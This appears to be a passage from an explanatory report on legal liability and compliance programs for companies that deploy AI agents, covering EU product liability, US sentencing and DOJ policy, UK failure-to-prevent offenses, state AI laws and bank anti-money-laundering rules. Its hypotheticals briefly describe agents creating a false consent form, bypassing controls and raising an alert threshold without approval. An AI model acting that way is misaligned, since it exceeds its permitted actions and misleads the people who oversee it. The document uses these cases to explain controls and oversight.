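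The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release when judging this, so a developer can't dismiss a dangerous plan merely because the agent devised it later.

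If the burst pipe were in Germany and the new rules applied, the neighbor might sue the agent's developer without identifying anybody's mistake. The directive covers damage to a private home, death, personal injury and the loss of some personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a customer who wrongly lost the price of a heater because of an agent-written refund plan. Businesses can't use it to recover their own losses either.

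The directive is aimed mainly at manufacturers, but a deployer that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can take on the manufacturer's liability. Writing a template probably doesn't count as a substantial modification in most cases, but retraining an agent to control equipment it was never designed for might.

Records still matter even though care is no defense. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer does not, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A developer that discarded the agent's logs could therefore lose a case it might have won with them, for example by showing that the property manager had switched off a freeze alarm.

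## Seeking credit from prosecutors and sentencing courts

Taking care is often no defense in US criminal law either, since a company can be guilty of an employee's crime even if it had forbidden the conduct. But prosecutors may decline to charge a company because it has a compliance program, and courts may reduce its fine. In the United Kingdom, good procedures are a complete defense to two corporate crimes, failing to prevent bribery and failing to prevent fraud.

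Suppose a wheelchair seller with 400 employees uses an AI agent to bill Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people. For each sale, the agent reads the doctor's order, writes a plan for preparing the claim, and submits the claim. To meet a revenue target, two billing clerks tell the agent to add a custom seat to every claim. Medicare loses $10 million before anyone stops them.

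### How a US court sets the fine

The US Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, writes guidelines that federal judges must consider but need not follow. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a judge calculates a company's fine in three steps:

1. The base fine is the largest of three figures: an amount from a table that reflects the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain, and any loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
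2. The culpability score starts at 5. The judge adds points for the involvement of senior people, similar past misconduct, violation of a court order, or obstruction of justice. The judge subtracts 3 points for an effective compliance program. The judge also subtracts 1 point if the company accepts responsibility, 2 if it also cooperates fully, or 5 if it also reported the crime promptly, before the government was about to find out.
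3. Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier. The judge multiplies the base fine by both and chooses a fine between the two results.

If the wheelchair company's base fine is the $10 million loss, and only the two clerks were involved, the ranges are:

| What the company can show | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in its favor | 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $10 million to $20 million |
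| An effective program | 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | $4 million to $8 million |
| Full cooperation, no program | 3 | 0.60 to 1.20 | $6 million to $12 million |
| Full cooperation and an effective program | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $500,000 to $2 million |
| Prompt self-reporting, no program | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $500,000 to $2 million |

A company that reports itself in time can therefore reach the lowest range without any program. A program would lower its score from 0 to −3. Both scores have the same multipliers, although the judge may treat a score below zero as a reason to choose a fine near the bottom of the range. But a company that never checks its claims is unlikely to discover the fraud before the government does.

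The judge adds any profit from the crime that the company hasn't repaid, and the statute it violated may cap the fine. These fine rules exclude environmental crimes and most food and drug crimes, so a convicted drug maker usually can't claim the three points.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the base fines for crimes committed on or after November 1, 2026, to account for inflation. The base fine for a crime at offense level 28, for example, rose from $10 million to $15 million. The inflation amendment did not change the multipliers, so for a company that would otherwise score 5, an effective program now takes $9 million off the minimum fine for such a crime, up from $6 million.

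### How a company loses the reduction

A company loses the three points if it learns of a crime and unreasonably delays reporting it, although it may take a reasonable time to investigate first. It also generally loses them if a high-level manager took part in, condoned, or was willfully ignorant of the crime. High-level managers include directors, executives, and the heads of major functions such as sales or finance.

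If the person was less senior but had substantial authority, such as a plant manager or an employee who can set prices, the judge must presume that the program was ineffective unless the company proves otherwise. The company can avoid both rules only if its compliance chief reports directly to the board, its program caught the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, the company promptly told the authorities, and nobody who ran the program was involved.

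Senior involvement also adds points. If a regional billing manager with substantial authority had joined the clerks, the company's score would rise to 7 and its range to between $14 million and $28 million. If the finance director had joined them, the score would be 8 and the range $16 million to $32 million.

The manual defines an agent, a high-level manager and a person with substantial authority as "individuals". An AI agent that sets prices may have as much discretion as a sales manager, but it isn't an individual, so its conduct does not by itself add points or forfeit the reduction, though the conduct of the people around it can. A manager who knows of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate, but doesn't investigate, is willfully ignorant. If the finance director received a weekly report showing that custom seats had jumped from 8% of claims to 100%, and asked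 no questions, the company would have trouble keeping its three-point reduction.

If the agent had started adding seats without any instruction, there might be no crime to sentence, because fraud requires a guilty state of mind. Prosecutors would probably have to find someone who learned of the false claims and let them continue, and the company's fine would then depend partly on how senior that person was.

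### Which parts of an effective program an agent can supply

Under guideline 8B2.1, in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2024), an effective program has at least seven elements:

1. standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime;
2. oversight by the board, with named people responsible for the program;
3. reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of illegal conduct out of positions of authority;
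4. training and regular communication;
5. monitoring, periodic evaluation, and a way to report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation;
6. incentives to comply, and discipline for those who don't;
7. a suitable response to any crime, including changes to the program if necessary.

The company must also assess its risk of crime periodically and adjust all seven elements to match.

An agent can write the standards and procedures. The manual defines them as standards of conduct and "internal controls that are reasonably capable of reducing the likelihood of criminal conduct", and doesn't restrict who writes them. A procedure written at runtime is harder to defend, because the company must "establish" its procedures and the program must already be in place when the crime occurs. Such a procedure can also fail as a control. In the wheelchair case, the agent wrote its billing plans on the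 clerks' instructions, so the plans were the means of committing the fraud. A template that the clerks could not change, with software that rejected any item not on the doctor's order, would have been a control.

The company must make specific people responsible for the program. Whoever runs it from day to day needs enough resources, suitable authority and direct access to the board. Directors have to know what the program contains and how it operates, which they can realistically do for a template but not for hundreds of plans a day. An agent can prepare the directors' reports from logs and test results.

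The element on past misconduct also concerns individuals. An AI agent could help with background checks, but the manual has no equivalent rule against giving authority to an agent with a record of breaking rules. A prosecutor could still argue that a company that kept using such an agent had failed to monitor it properly.

Training is for directors, managers, employees and, where appropriate, the company's other human representatives. An agent can write a lesson suited to each job, which a small company might otherwise struggle to afford. But a company can't train its staff on a plan that doesn't exist yet, so the wheelchair company could instead teach its clerks what the template requires, why they may not bill for an item that no doctor ordered, and whom to tell if a colleague does.

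Agents have the most to offer in monitoring. A human auditor might check 50 claims a month, while an agent could compare every claim with its order and flag the extra seats on the first day. Someone independent of that agent still has to evaluate whether the monitoring works. It is debatable whether an agent could also run the reporting line. It could take anonymous reports at any hour, but employees might not trust it to keep them confidential, and a person with authority has to act on them.

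Discipline is the hardest element to apply to an agent. According to the manual's commentary, "adequate discipline of individuals responsible for an offense" is a necessary part of enforcement. The company can dismiss the two clerks. It can also restrict the agent or switch it off, but that is closer to repairing a machine. If the agent bypassed a control on its own, the company should look for the person who approved a weak template or ignored the alerts. If an honest search finds no one at fault, the company can argue that there was nobody to discipline. The company should also review its incentives, because the revenue target encouraged the clerks to cheat. Lee and colleagues found that an instruction to finish every task can have a similar effect on an agent.

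After a crime, an agent can rewrite the faulty template within minutes, but people have to decide whether to repay Medicare and report the fraud, and whether the new template is any better. Speed matters because a second, similar crime casts doubt on the whole program, and an agent can repeat the same false claim hundreds of times in a day.

A company must meet all seven requirements to get the reduction, although small organizations can do so less formally, for example by training employees in staff meetings. A company with excellent automated controls but nobody in charge of the program gets none of the three points. The judge may still consider its partial success when choosing a fine within the range, which for the wheelchair company could mean paying closer to $10 million than $20 million.

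### How often courts grant the reduction

*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) reviews the Sentencing Commission's data on 4,946 organizations sentenced in fiscal years 1992 to 2021. Only 11 received the reduction for an effective compliance program. Judges applied the fine rules to only 2,421 of the organizations, but even among those, only about 0.5% received the reduction.

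Most of the organizations (89.6%) had no compliance program to claim credit for. About 70% had fewer than 50 employees. Of the organizations sentenced under the fine rules, 58.3% received higher scores because people with authority were involved in the offense or tolerated it, which can also disqualify an organization from the reduction.

Programs have since become more common among sentenced organizations, but credit for them has not. In fiscal 2021, 58% of those organizations reported having a program, compared with less than 20% in every year before 2018. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors Applied to Determine Fines Imposed on Sentenced Organizations* recorded no reductions for effective programs among 31 organizations sentenced under the fine rules in fiscal 2024. In fiscal 2025, one of 36 had an effective program, according to the Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*.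 The Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* lists the other 35 as having no program, but it has only two categories, so some may have had one the court considered ineffective.

These figures include only convicted organizations, so they don't show that good programs are worthless. The Commission doesn't collect data on deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors agree to drop or not bring charges if a company meets certain conditions. Suppose employees commit crimes at 1,000 companies, of which 300 have good programs. If prosecutors convict 5 of those 300 and 500 of the other 700, about 1% of the convicted companies have a good program, even though 30% of all the companies do.

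The figures would also fit if programs accomplish little and judges rightly refuse to reward them. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how many companies with good programs avoided charges, and why. The 11 successful cases don't help much either, because the court reports that Grilli and colleagues used did not describe the programs in enough detail to show how they met the requirements. None of the 11 organizations had reported its own crime. Seven had received extra points because senior staff were involved in the crime or tolerated it, which suggests that a company can sometimes overcome the presumption against it.

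### Why the charging decision matters more

A company whose fine is greatly reduced still has a conviction, which can cost it far more than the fine. A company convicted of defrauding Medicare, for example, generally can't take part in federal health programs for at least five years. A business that depends on selling wheelchairs to Medicare patients might not survive that exclusion.

On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice announced its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy for criminal cases. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that the previous version, from May 2025, applied only to the Criminal Division, while the new one covers all corporate criminal matters except certain antitrust violations. In October 2026, MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reported that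 prosecutors in the department's new Fraud Division should also follow these broader policies.

The best result under the policy is a declination, in which prosecutors bring no charges. To qualify, a company has to report the crime voluntarily, cooperate fully, fix the problem promptly, and have no serious aggravating circumstances. It still has to give up its profits from the crime.

A company that cooperates and fixes the problem can narrowly miss a declination, perhaps because it reported too late to count as voluntary. According to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*, such a company normally gets a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, a penalty reduction of 50% to 75%, and no outside compliance monitor. Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026) adds that other companies that cooperate and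 fix the problem can get up to 50% off the guideline fine range, but prosecutors may require a guilty plea.

If the wheelchair company cooperated but had no program, its guideline range would start at $6 million. With a 50% to 75% reduction from that figure, it would pay a penalty of $1.5 million to $3 million and have no conviction. With a declination, it would pay no fine.

The program can reveal the crime early enough for the company to report it voluntarily. An agent that flagged the extra seats in the first week would give the company that chance if somebody read the alert. According to the Department of Justice, prosecutors assess the program both as it stood at the time of the offense and as it stands at the time of the charging decision. But a judge deducts the three points from the company's score only if the program existed at the time of the offense. If the company adopted its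 first template a month after discovering the fraud, the template would not lower its score, but it could still help persuade prosecutors not to charge.

These rewards depend on prosecutors' discretion, and a company generally can't ask a court to enforce the policy. The department can also change it, as it did twice between May 2025 and March 2026.

### What prosecutors ask about AI

The department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* groups its questions under the three broad ones about design, good faith and results. In September 2024, the department added questions about AI. Prosecutors consider what technology a company and its employees use to do business, and whether the company has assessed the risks, according to the Department of Justice. One question, as summarized by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, is how the company judges AI's potential effect on its ability to obey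 criminal laws. In assessing its agent, the wheelchair company should therefore have considered what a dishonest clerk could make the agent do, as well as what mistakes the agent might make by itself.

Nicole Argentieri, the senior official who announced the changes, said prosecutors would look for tools that confirm the accuracy or reliability of business data. NAVEX's *Criminal Division’s Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs September 2024 Updates Review* also quotes Argentieri on whether a company tests its technology to see if it is "functioning as intended and consistent with the company’s code of conduct." An agent can meet only half of that test, as the wheelchair company's agent did when it worked exactly as the clerks intended but broke the company's rules with every claim.

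The evaluation document also asks what baseline of human decision-making a company uses to assess its AI. A company that has compared its agent's procedures with those of experienced employees on the same accounts can answer with that comparison.

Argentieri also cited false approvals and AI-generated documents as examples of crimes that new technology makes easier. A clerk could ask a language model to write a doctor's order for a custom seat, with a plausible medical reason, in seconds. An agent can also create a false approval without any dishonest person asking for it, as happened with the false consent form in the scooter case. A file with an order and an approval for every claim is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. The company can strengthen it by recording approvals in a system that the agent can't write to, and by phoning the doctors named on a random sample of orders.

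The guidance of December 3, 2026, goes further and applies to companies that merely use advanced AI as well as those that develop it, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026). Smalley describes a nine-page memo that calls for rigorous internal controls so that companies can make sure their technology works as planned and quickly find and fix problems. The memo draws on a White House accord from September 2026. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials emphasized controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing.

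The department also said it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI. The memo therefore doesn't forbid runtime procedures or require a person to approve each one. It affects how prosecutors judge a company after something goes wrong. It is too new for any case to show how strictly they will apply it. The memo's emphasis on independent testing should concern companies whose only check on an agent is a second copy of the same model.

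### The UK offenses of failing to prevent bribery and fraud

Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a business is guilty if a person associated with it pays a bribe to win business or an advantage for it. The business has a defense if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such bribery. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force since September 1, 2025, a large organization is guilty if an associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organization or its clients. It has a defense if it had prevention procedures that were reasonable in all the circumstances, or if it was reasonable to have none.

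An organization counts as large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million. The bribery offense applies to organizations of any size. For both offenses, the defendant must prove the defense on the balance of probabilities, and the fine is unlimited. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2019 that "adequate" should not be a stricter standard than "reasonable in all the circumstances", so the two standards are probably close.

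Official guidance on each offense has six principles: proportionate procedures, commitment by top management, risk assessment, due diligence, communication and training, and monitoring and review. These resemble the US elements, and agents can help with them about as much. An agent could draft a risk assessment or write a plan for investigating each new supplier, but it can't provide top management's commitment. The fraud guidance also says that an organization that chooses not to adopt procedures against a particular risk should record the name and position of whoever authorized that choice, but an agent that leaves a risk out of its plan without saying so creates no such record.

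The best-known test of the bribery defense is *R v Skansen Interiors* (2018). Skansen was a refurbishment contractor with about 30 employees, whose managing director had paid bribes to win office contracts. New management discovered the payments and reported them to the authorities. At trial, the company argued that a business of its size didn't need elaborate rules, and that its general policies on honesty and its controls on payments were adequate. The jury convicted it, but the judge imposed no punishment because the company was by then dormant and had no assets.

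Jurors don't give reasons, and a Crown Court verdict binds no other court, so *Skansen* doesn't establish what procedures would have been adequate. But it suggests that a general commitment to honesty is weak evidence of adequate procedures, even for a small company that reported itself. Instructing an agent to "follow the law" is a similarly general commitment. A company would do better with a template that stops the agent from paying a new consultant until a named manager has checked who owns the consultancy and what work it did.

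The wording of the defenses also makes timing important. The bribery defense requires a company to have had its procedures "in place", and a template adopted last year clearly meets that requirement. If an agent writes a plan for checking a consultant and pays the consultant a minute later, the company can argue that the plan was in place before the payment. It would still have to show that the plan was adequate, and it couldn't claim to have communicated the plan to anyone.

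An AI agent probably can't be an associated person. Both statutes refer to a "person", which in UK legislation includes companies and other organizations but not software. The associated person must also have committed the underlying bribery or fraud, or at least done something that would amount to it, and fraud requires dishonesty. But the humans and companies involved can be associated persons. An employee who uses an agent to deceive customers is one, and a vendor that runs an agent to negotiate sales on a company's behalf could be. A vendor that only supplies the software is probably providing a service to the company rather than acting for it.

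If an agent misleads customers and no person behaved dishonestly, a company charged with failing to prevent fraud can argue that no associated person committed a fraud. This is simpler than proving that its procedures were reasonable. The argument becomes weaker once an employee learns what the agent is telling customers and lets it continue for the sake of sales.

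## Relying on a regulatory safe harbor

A safe harbor leaves less to officials' discretion than credit from prosecutors does. But the protection depends on exact wording and dates, so a company that uses agents should check four things before relying on it:

1. Is the safe harbor in force, or has somebody only enacted or proposed it?
2. Which claims does it stop? Protection from a state attorney general may not help against a customer's lawsuit.
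3. What has to conform? It could be a fixed document, a product, or a management system, meaning the continuing routine by which people set rules, check them and correct them.
4. Can an agent-written procedure meet that condition?

### Colorado's repealed AI Act

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI statute. The Act covered "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It required their developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A deployer that met the Act's specific requirements, including a documented risk management program and regular impact assessments, would have gained a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The Act also offered an affirmative defense to a company that found and fixed its own violation and otherwise followed a recognized standard,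 such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A lender whose agent wrote a new plan for assessing each applicant might have qualified for the safe harbor. The Act required the lender to review and update its program throughout the AI system's life, so the protection depended on how the lender managed the system. The lender could have relied on its rules for testing the agent's plans and correcting bad ones. It would not have had to present each plan as its program.

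This protection never took effect. Legislators postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, and on May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care and the risk-management requirements. The presumption and the affirmative defense ended with the old Act. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, although the firm warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

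Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" when signing the original Act, and set up a working group to revise it. Businesses lobbied against the cost, and x.AI asked a federal court to block enforcement. The new law relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge bad ones.

The main argument against the change is that individual challenges can miss a pattern. A rejected borrower who receives an explanation can't see how the lender's system treated 5,000 other applicants, but an impact assessment might reveal that the system rejects one group more often. The repeal also removed the kind of incentive Arlen and Kraakman recommended, because a lender no longer earns a presumption by looking for discrimination.

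The remaining protection is a chance to fix mistakes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to cure a violation if a cure is possible. The attorney general can refuse if the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the right to cure expires on January 1, 2030. A company doesn't need good procedures to get the 60 days. But an agent can send the same defective notice to thousands of people before anyone catches the error, and the attorney general could argue that these were repeated violations.

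Procedures still matter under the new law, but mostly as duties. A person who suffers an adverse decision can ask for human review, which the deployer must provide where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, the authority to overturn the decision, and information about the main factors behind the system's output, and may not simply defer to that output. If the lender's agent wrote its plan at runtime and then discarded it, the reviewer may be unable to identify those factors. Deployers must also keep compliance records for at least three years.

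People can't sue under the new law, but they can sue under Colorado's antidiscrimination laws. In those suits, courts will divide liability between developers and deployers according to fault. A lender with a serious testing program could cite it to argue for a smaller share. The lender can't use a contract to pass its own liability for discrimination to the developer, because the new law makes such terms void.

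### Texas, Ohio and the European Union

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since January 1, 2026. Most of its rules for businesses prohibit intentional misuse, such as deploying an AI system to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the company 60 days to cure the violation. For the cure to count, the company must document it and make any changes to its internal policies needed to prevent another violation.

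The Act also protects a company that discovers its own violation through certain means, including feedback from a customer or another company, testing, and internal review. An internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with NIST's framework profile for generative AI or another recognized risk framework. Following NIST's profile is therefore not a complete defense, because the company still has to find the violation.

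The frameworks describe continuing work, such as assigning responsibility and measuring risk, so this protection also attaches to a management system. Suppose a lender samples 300 of its agent's plans and finds that some reject applicants because of their religion. The lender can argue that it found the violation through testing or internal review, even though nobody approved the individual plans. If a state investigator found the problem first, an excellent risk framework alone wouldn't give the lender this protection.

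Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is an older type of safe harbor. It gives a business an affirmative defense to tort claims that inadequate security caused a data breach. The business must create, maintain, and comply with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A small business can have a simpler program than a large one. If the framework's publisher revises it, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

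A regulatory safe harbor defense combines a document with a management system. An agent can draft the written program and can probably also adjust the security settings it covers. Suppose an agent rewrites a company's firewall rules 40 times a night. If the program sets limits on those changes and requires staff to test a sample, the company can argue that it complied. If the program requires a manager to approve every change and no manager saw these, the company broke its own program and may lose the defense. The defense covers data breaches, so it would not help a retailer whose agent wrongly refused a refund.

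The protection in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies mainly to products. Developers of high-risk AI systems must meet requirements that include risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. European standards bodies write technical standards, called harmonized standards, at the European Commission's request. If a system conforms to one, regulators must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, so conforming to a draft isn't enough.

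The presumption is of limited help to an employer that buys a conforming recruitment agent, because it concerns the system's design, such as whether it keeps adequate logs. It doesn't establish that the agent's plan for screening a particular applicant is lawful, or that the employer supervised the agent properly. Under the Act, a change that the developer planned and assessed in advance doesn't count as a substantial modification requiring a new assessment, much as an ointment's mixing time can vary within an approved range.

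As adopted, the EU AI Act applied most of its high-risk requirements from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A developer should check the current official text for the date that applies to its type of system, then check whether the Official Journal lists the standard it plans to use.

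| Law | What has to conform | What the protection covers | Use for agent-written procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 Act | A management system | Nothing, since Colorado repealed it | None |
| Texas's AI Act | A management system, for the internal-review route | Enforcement by the attorney general | The company can find and correct bad procedures |
| Ohio's Data Protection Act | A written program that the business maintains and follows | Tort claims over data breaches | The agent can work within the program's limits |
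| EU AI Act | A product | The Act's own requirements for high-risk systems | Limited, since the presumption concerns the system's design |

### FinCEN's proposed protection for banks

US banks may gain a broader safe harbor. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires them to try to detect money laundering, which disguises the origin of criminal profits. They generally have 30 days to report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, starting when they detect the facts that make it suspicious. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that enforces the Act, proposed a rule that separates "establishing" an anti-money-laundering program from "maintaining" it.

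To establish a program, a bank would have to design one with four parts:

1. policies, procedures and controls based on the bank's risks, including a way to assess those risks;
2. independent testing;
3. a compliance officer located in the United States;
4. ongoing training for employees.

According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), once a bank has established its program, the bureau generally would not take enforcement action unless the bank had a significant or systemic failure to maintain it. A similar limit would apply to what the proposal calls significant supervisory actions by other agencies acting on FinCEN's behalf. To maintain the program, the bank would have to carry it out "in all material respects."

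Suppose a bank's program requires staff to review every alert within 20 days, and software generates 100,000 alerts a year. The bank should be safe from these actions if staff review 50 alerts late, but probably not if they review 30,000 late. The limit protects the bank only against complaints about how it carried out its program. If the program was badly designed, the bank counts as never having established it, and FinCEN could act without showing a significant or systemic failure to carry it out.

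The proposal is a reaction against supervision that rewards paperwork. FinCEN quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint that supervisors have shown a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation." The agency wants banks to spend more on risky customers and less on safe ones without fearing criticism from examiners. But the proposal could also reward paperwork, because a bank that qualifies based on its program's design gains protection from complaints about how it runs the program, and Krawiec objected that a good design is easy to imitate.

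FinCEN warns that "paper programs" would not qualify. In its example, a bank's testing reveals that a new type of customer is high-risk. If the bank keeps treating those customers as low-risk without changing its controls, its program is not reasonably designed. Examiners would also check whether the bank devoted the resources its program called for.

A bank can't rely on any of this yet. On October 26, 2026, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) described the rule as a proposal. Three other agencies that supervise banks and credit unions had proposed matching rules in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The final wording could differ, and the existing rules apply until a final rule takes effect.

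### What "established" means if agents rewrite the controls

FinCEN encourages banks to consider generative AI and says that responsible experiments with new technology would not by themselves increase the risk of enforcement. Its director would also consider whether a bank uses tools, such as AI, that demonstrate the effectiveness of its program. A bank would therefore need evidence that its agent catches more crime, because having an agent does not show that the program is effective.

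The proposed rule doesn't refer to any particular technology, so a bank has to apply its general wording to agents. The program must be in writing, and the board, an equivalent body or appropriate senior managers must approve it. The bank therefore starts with a fixed text, but it is hard to tell whether an agent that changes the controls is carrying out that text or replacing it.

Suppose a bank's software gives each group of alerts a risk score, and staff investigate every group that scores 20 or more. An agent that manages the system notices a backlog and raises the cutoff to 30. The number of investigations falls from 1,000 a week to 600. The bank's position depends on what its managers approved:

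- If the approved program fixed the cutoff at 20, the agent departed from it. This is a failure to maintain the program, so the bank keeps its protection unless the failure is significant or systemic. But an agent applies its mistake to every case. After 13 weeks, the bank would have 5,200 groups that nobody had investigated.
- If the approved program let the agent choose any cutoff, the agent did nothing that the program prohibited. The fault is in the design, and the proposed limit on enforcement doesn't cover design faults.
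- If the approved program allowed cutoffs between 15 and 20 and required the compliance officer to approve anything higher, the agent could adjust the cutoff within that range without changing the program. Software could have blocked the change to 30.

A bank that gives its agent unlimited freedom could therefore have less protection than one whose agent breaks a clear rule. The third program is the safest, as long as the bank tested the range before approving it.

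The bank also can't protect itself by never changing the approved text. FinCEN would require the bank to update its risk assessment promptly after any change that it knows, or has reason to know, significantly alters its risks. A program that was well designed in January could, by December, stop counting as established if the bank started serving riskier customers. Agents can help because they can examine new accounts every day. But suppose an agent records that customers who join through a new app generate four times as many alerts as others. That entry may give the bank reason to know of the risk, even if no employee reads it.

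People must also stay in charge. Under a 2020 statute, "persons in the United States" whom regulators can supervise must perform the duty to establish, maintain and enforce the program. FinCEN's proposal would still let staff abroad do some of the work, which suggests the responsible officer can delegate tasks. By the same reasoning, an agent could probably draft and test controls. A bank would have more trouble defending the arrangement if the officer could not explain what the agent had changed or why.

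### The Bank of America penalties

On October 13, 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America, consisting of a $1.2 billion FinCEN penalty for violations of the Bank Secrecy Act and an $11.6 million settlement with the Treasury's sanctions office. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed $750 million, the largest such penalty in its history. *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion* (2026) adds all three figures, but MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* reports that FinCEN credited the OCC's $750 million toward its $1.2 billion penalty.

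Although this case did not involve an AI agent, it is useful because an automated system failed to send suspicious activity to human investigators and the bank knew about the problem for years.

The clearest public description of the software comes from a related case. In June 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Merrill Lynch, the bank's brokerage arm, $7.5 million. As InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) reports, Merrill had delegated most of its anti-money-laundering work to Bank of America's company-wide program. The program's software, called Event Processor, worked in three steps:

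1. It combined related alerts about transactions into "Event Groups."
2. It gave each group a risk score.
3. It sent groups with a score of 20 or more for investigation. Merrill did not investigate the others for possible reports.

By April 2020, Merrill's own analyses had shown that some groups below 20 would have led to suspicious activity reports if anyone had investigated them. According to the SEC, Merrill and the bank did not change the cutoff until December 2023. They then reviewed old groups and filed numerous late reports. Merrill settled without admitting or denying the findings.

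The SEC's order concerned transactions at the brokerage, and the October penalties covered wider failures. But the OCC (2024) had also faulted the bank for a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for when alerts should trigger an investigation. In October 2026, the OCC found that the bank's system had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) also reports that the agency found that key staff lacked training and that internal audits had missed long-standing problems.

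In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which covers conduct from January 2018 to July 2025, Bank of America accepted the statement of facts and admitted that it had willfully failed to maintain an adequate program, to check accounts it held for foreign banks, and to file suspicious activity reports. It had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. In these civil cases, "willfully" includes reckless disregard and willful blindness, so the bank did not admit to knowing that its conduct was illegal or to having a bad purpose.

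A bank in this position can't defend itself by proving that its software ran as configured. The law requires it to report transactions that it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" are suspicious, and a score of 19 doesn't remove a reason for suspicion. People also chose the cutoff and could have changed it. Once the bank's own analysis showed that the cutoff was missing reportable activity, each month the bank kept using it made its position worse.

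Suppose software produces 10,000 groups of alerts in a month, of which 4,000 score 20 or more. If staff investigate all 4,000, they have followed the procedure. If the bank also investigates a random sample of 500 from the other 6,000 and finds that 10 of them, or 2%, need a report, it should expect about 120 reportable groups below the cutoff.

An agent that sets its own cutoffs creates the same problem, and it may also change them every week. The bank should sample below each cutoff or limit how often the agent can change them. An agent could also draw the samples and estimate what the bank is missing. This would be valuable only if somebody acted on the results, because otherwise the bank would build up a record of ignored warnings.

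Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that the Treasury found the bank relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other banks instead of its own systems. The bank replied that it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in fixing the problems. The spending didn't prevent the penalty, and the OCC found that the bank completed few of the important steps even after agreeing to the OCC's 2024 order.

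Another OCC case is closer to how a bank might use an agent. Willkie (2026) describes an order against a bank whose automated system sorted alerts and "auto-closed a very high percentage" of them, including some that needed further review. A bank that gave an agent this job would have to investigate a sample of the closed alerts. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* reports that the Bank of America case has made compliance officers aware of the need to oversee monitoring technology and to give investigators real authority.

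FinCEN's proposed rule would probably not have protected Bank of America. The rule's examples of a failure to carry out a program include consistently ignoring warnings and using monitoring systems that miss material volumes of transactions. The bank's failures lasted for years and involved late reports covering billions of dollars, so a court or regulator could hardly call them isolated or technical.

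### Why the bank guidance on model risk does not protect agents

Banks also use models to estimate things such as how likely a borrower is to default. On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance on the risk that such models are wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving."

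The same footnote tells banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The exclusion is therefore not permission to use agents without the testing that a bank gives ordinary models. It leaves the bank to decide what controls its agents need, and to defend that decision later.

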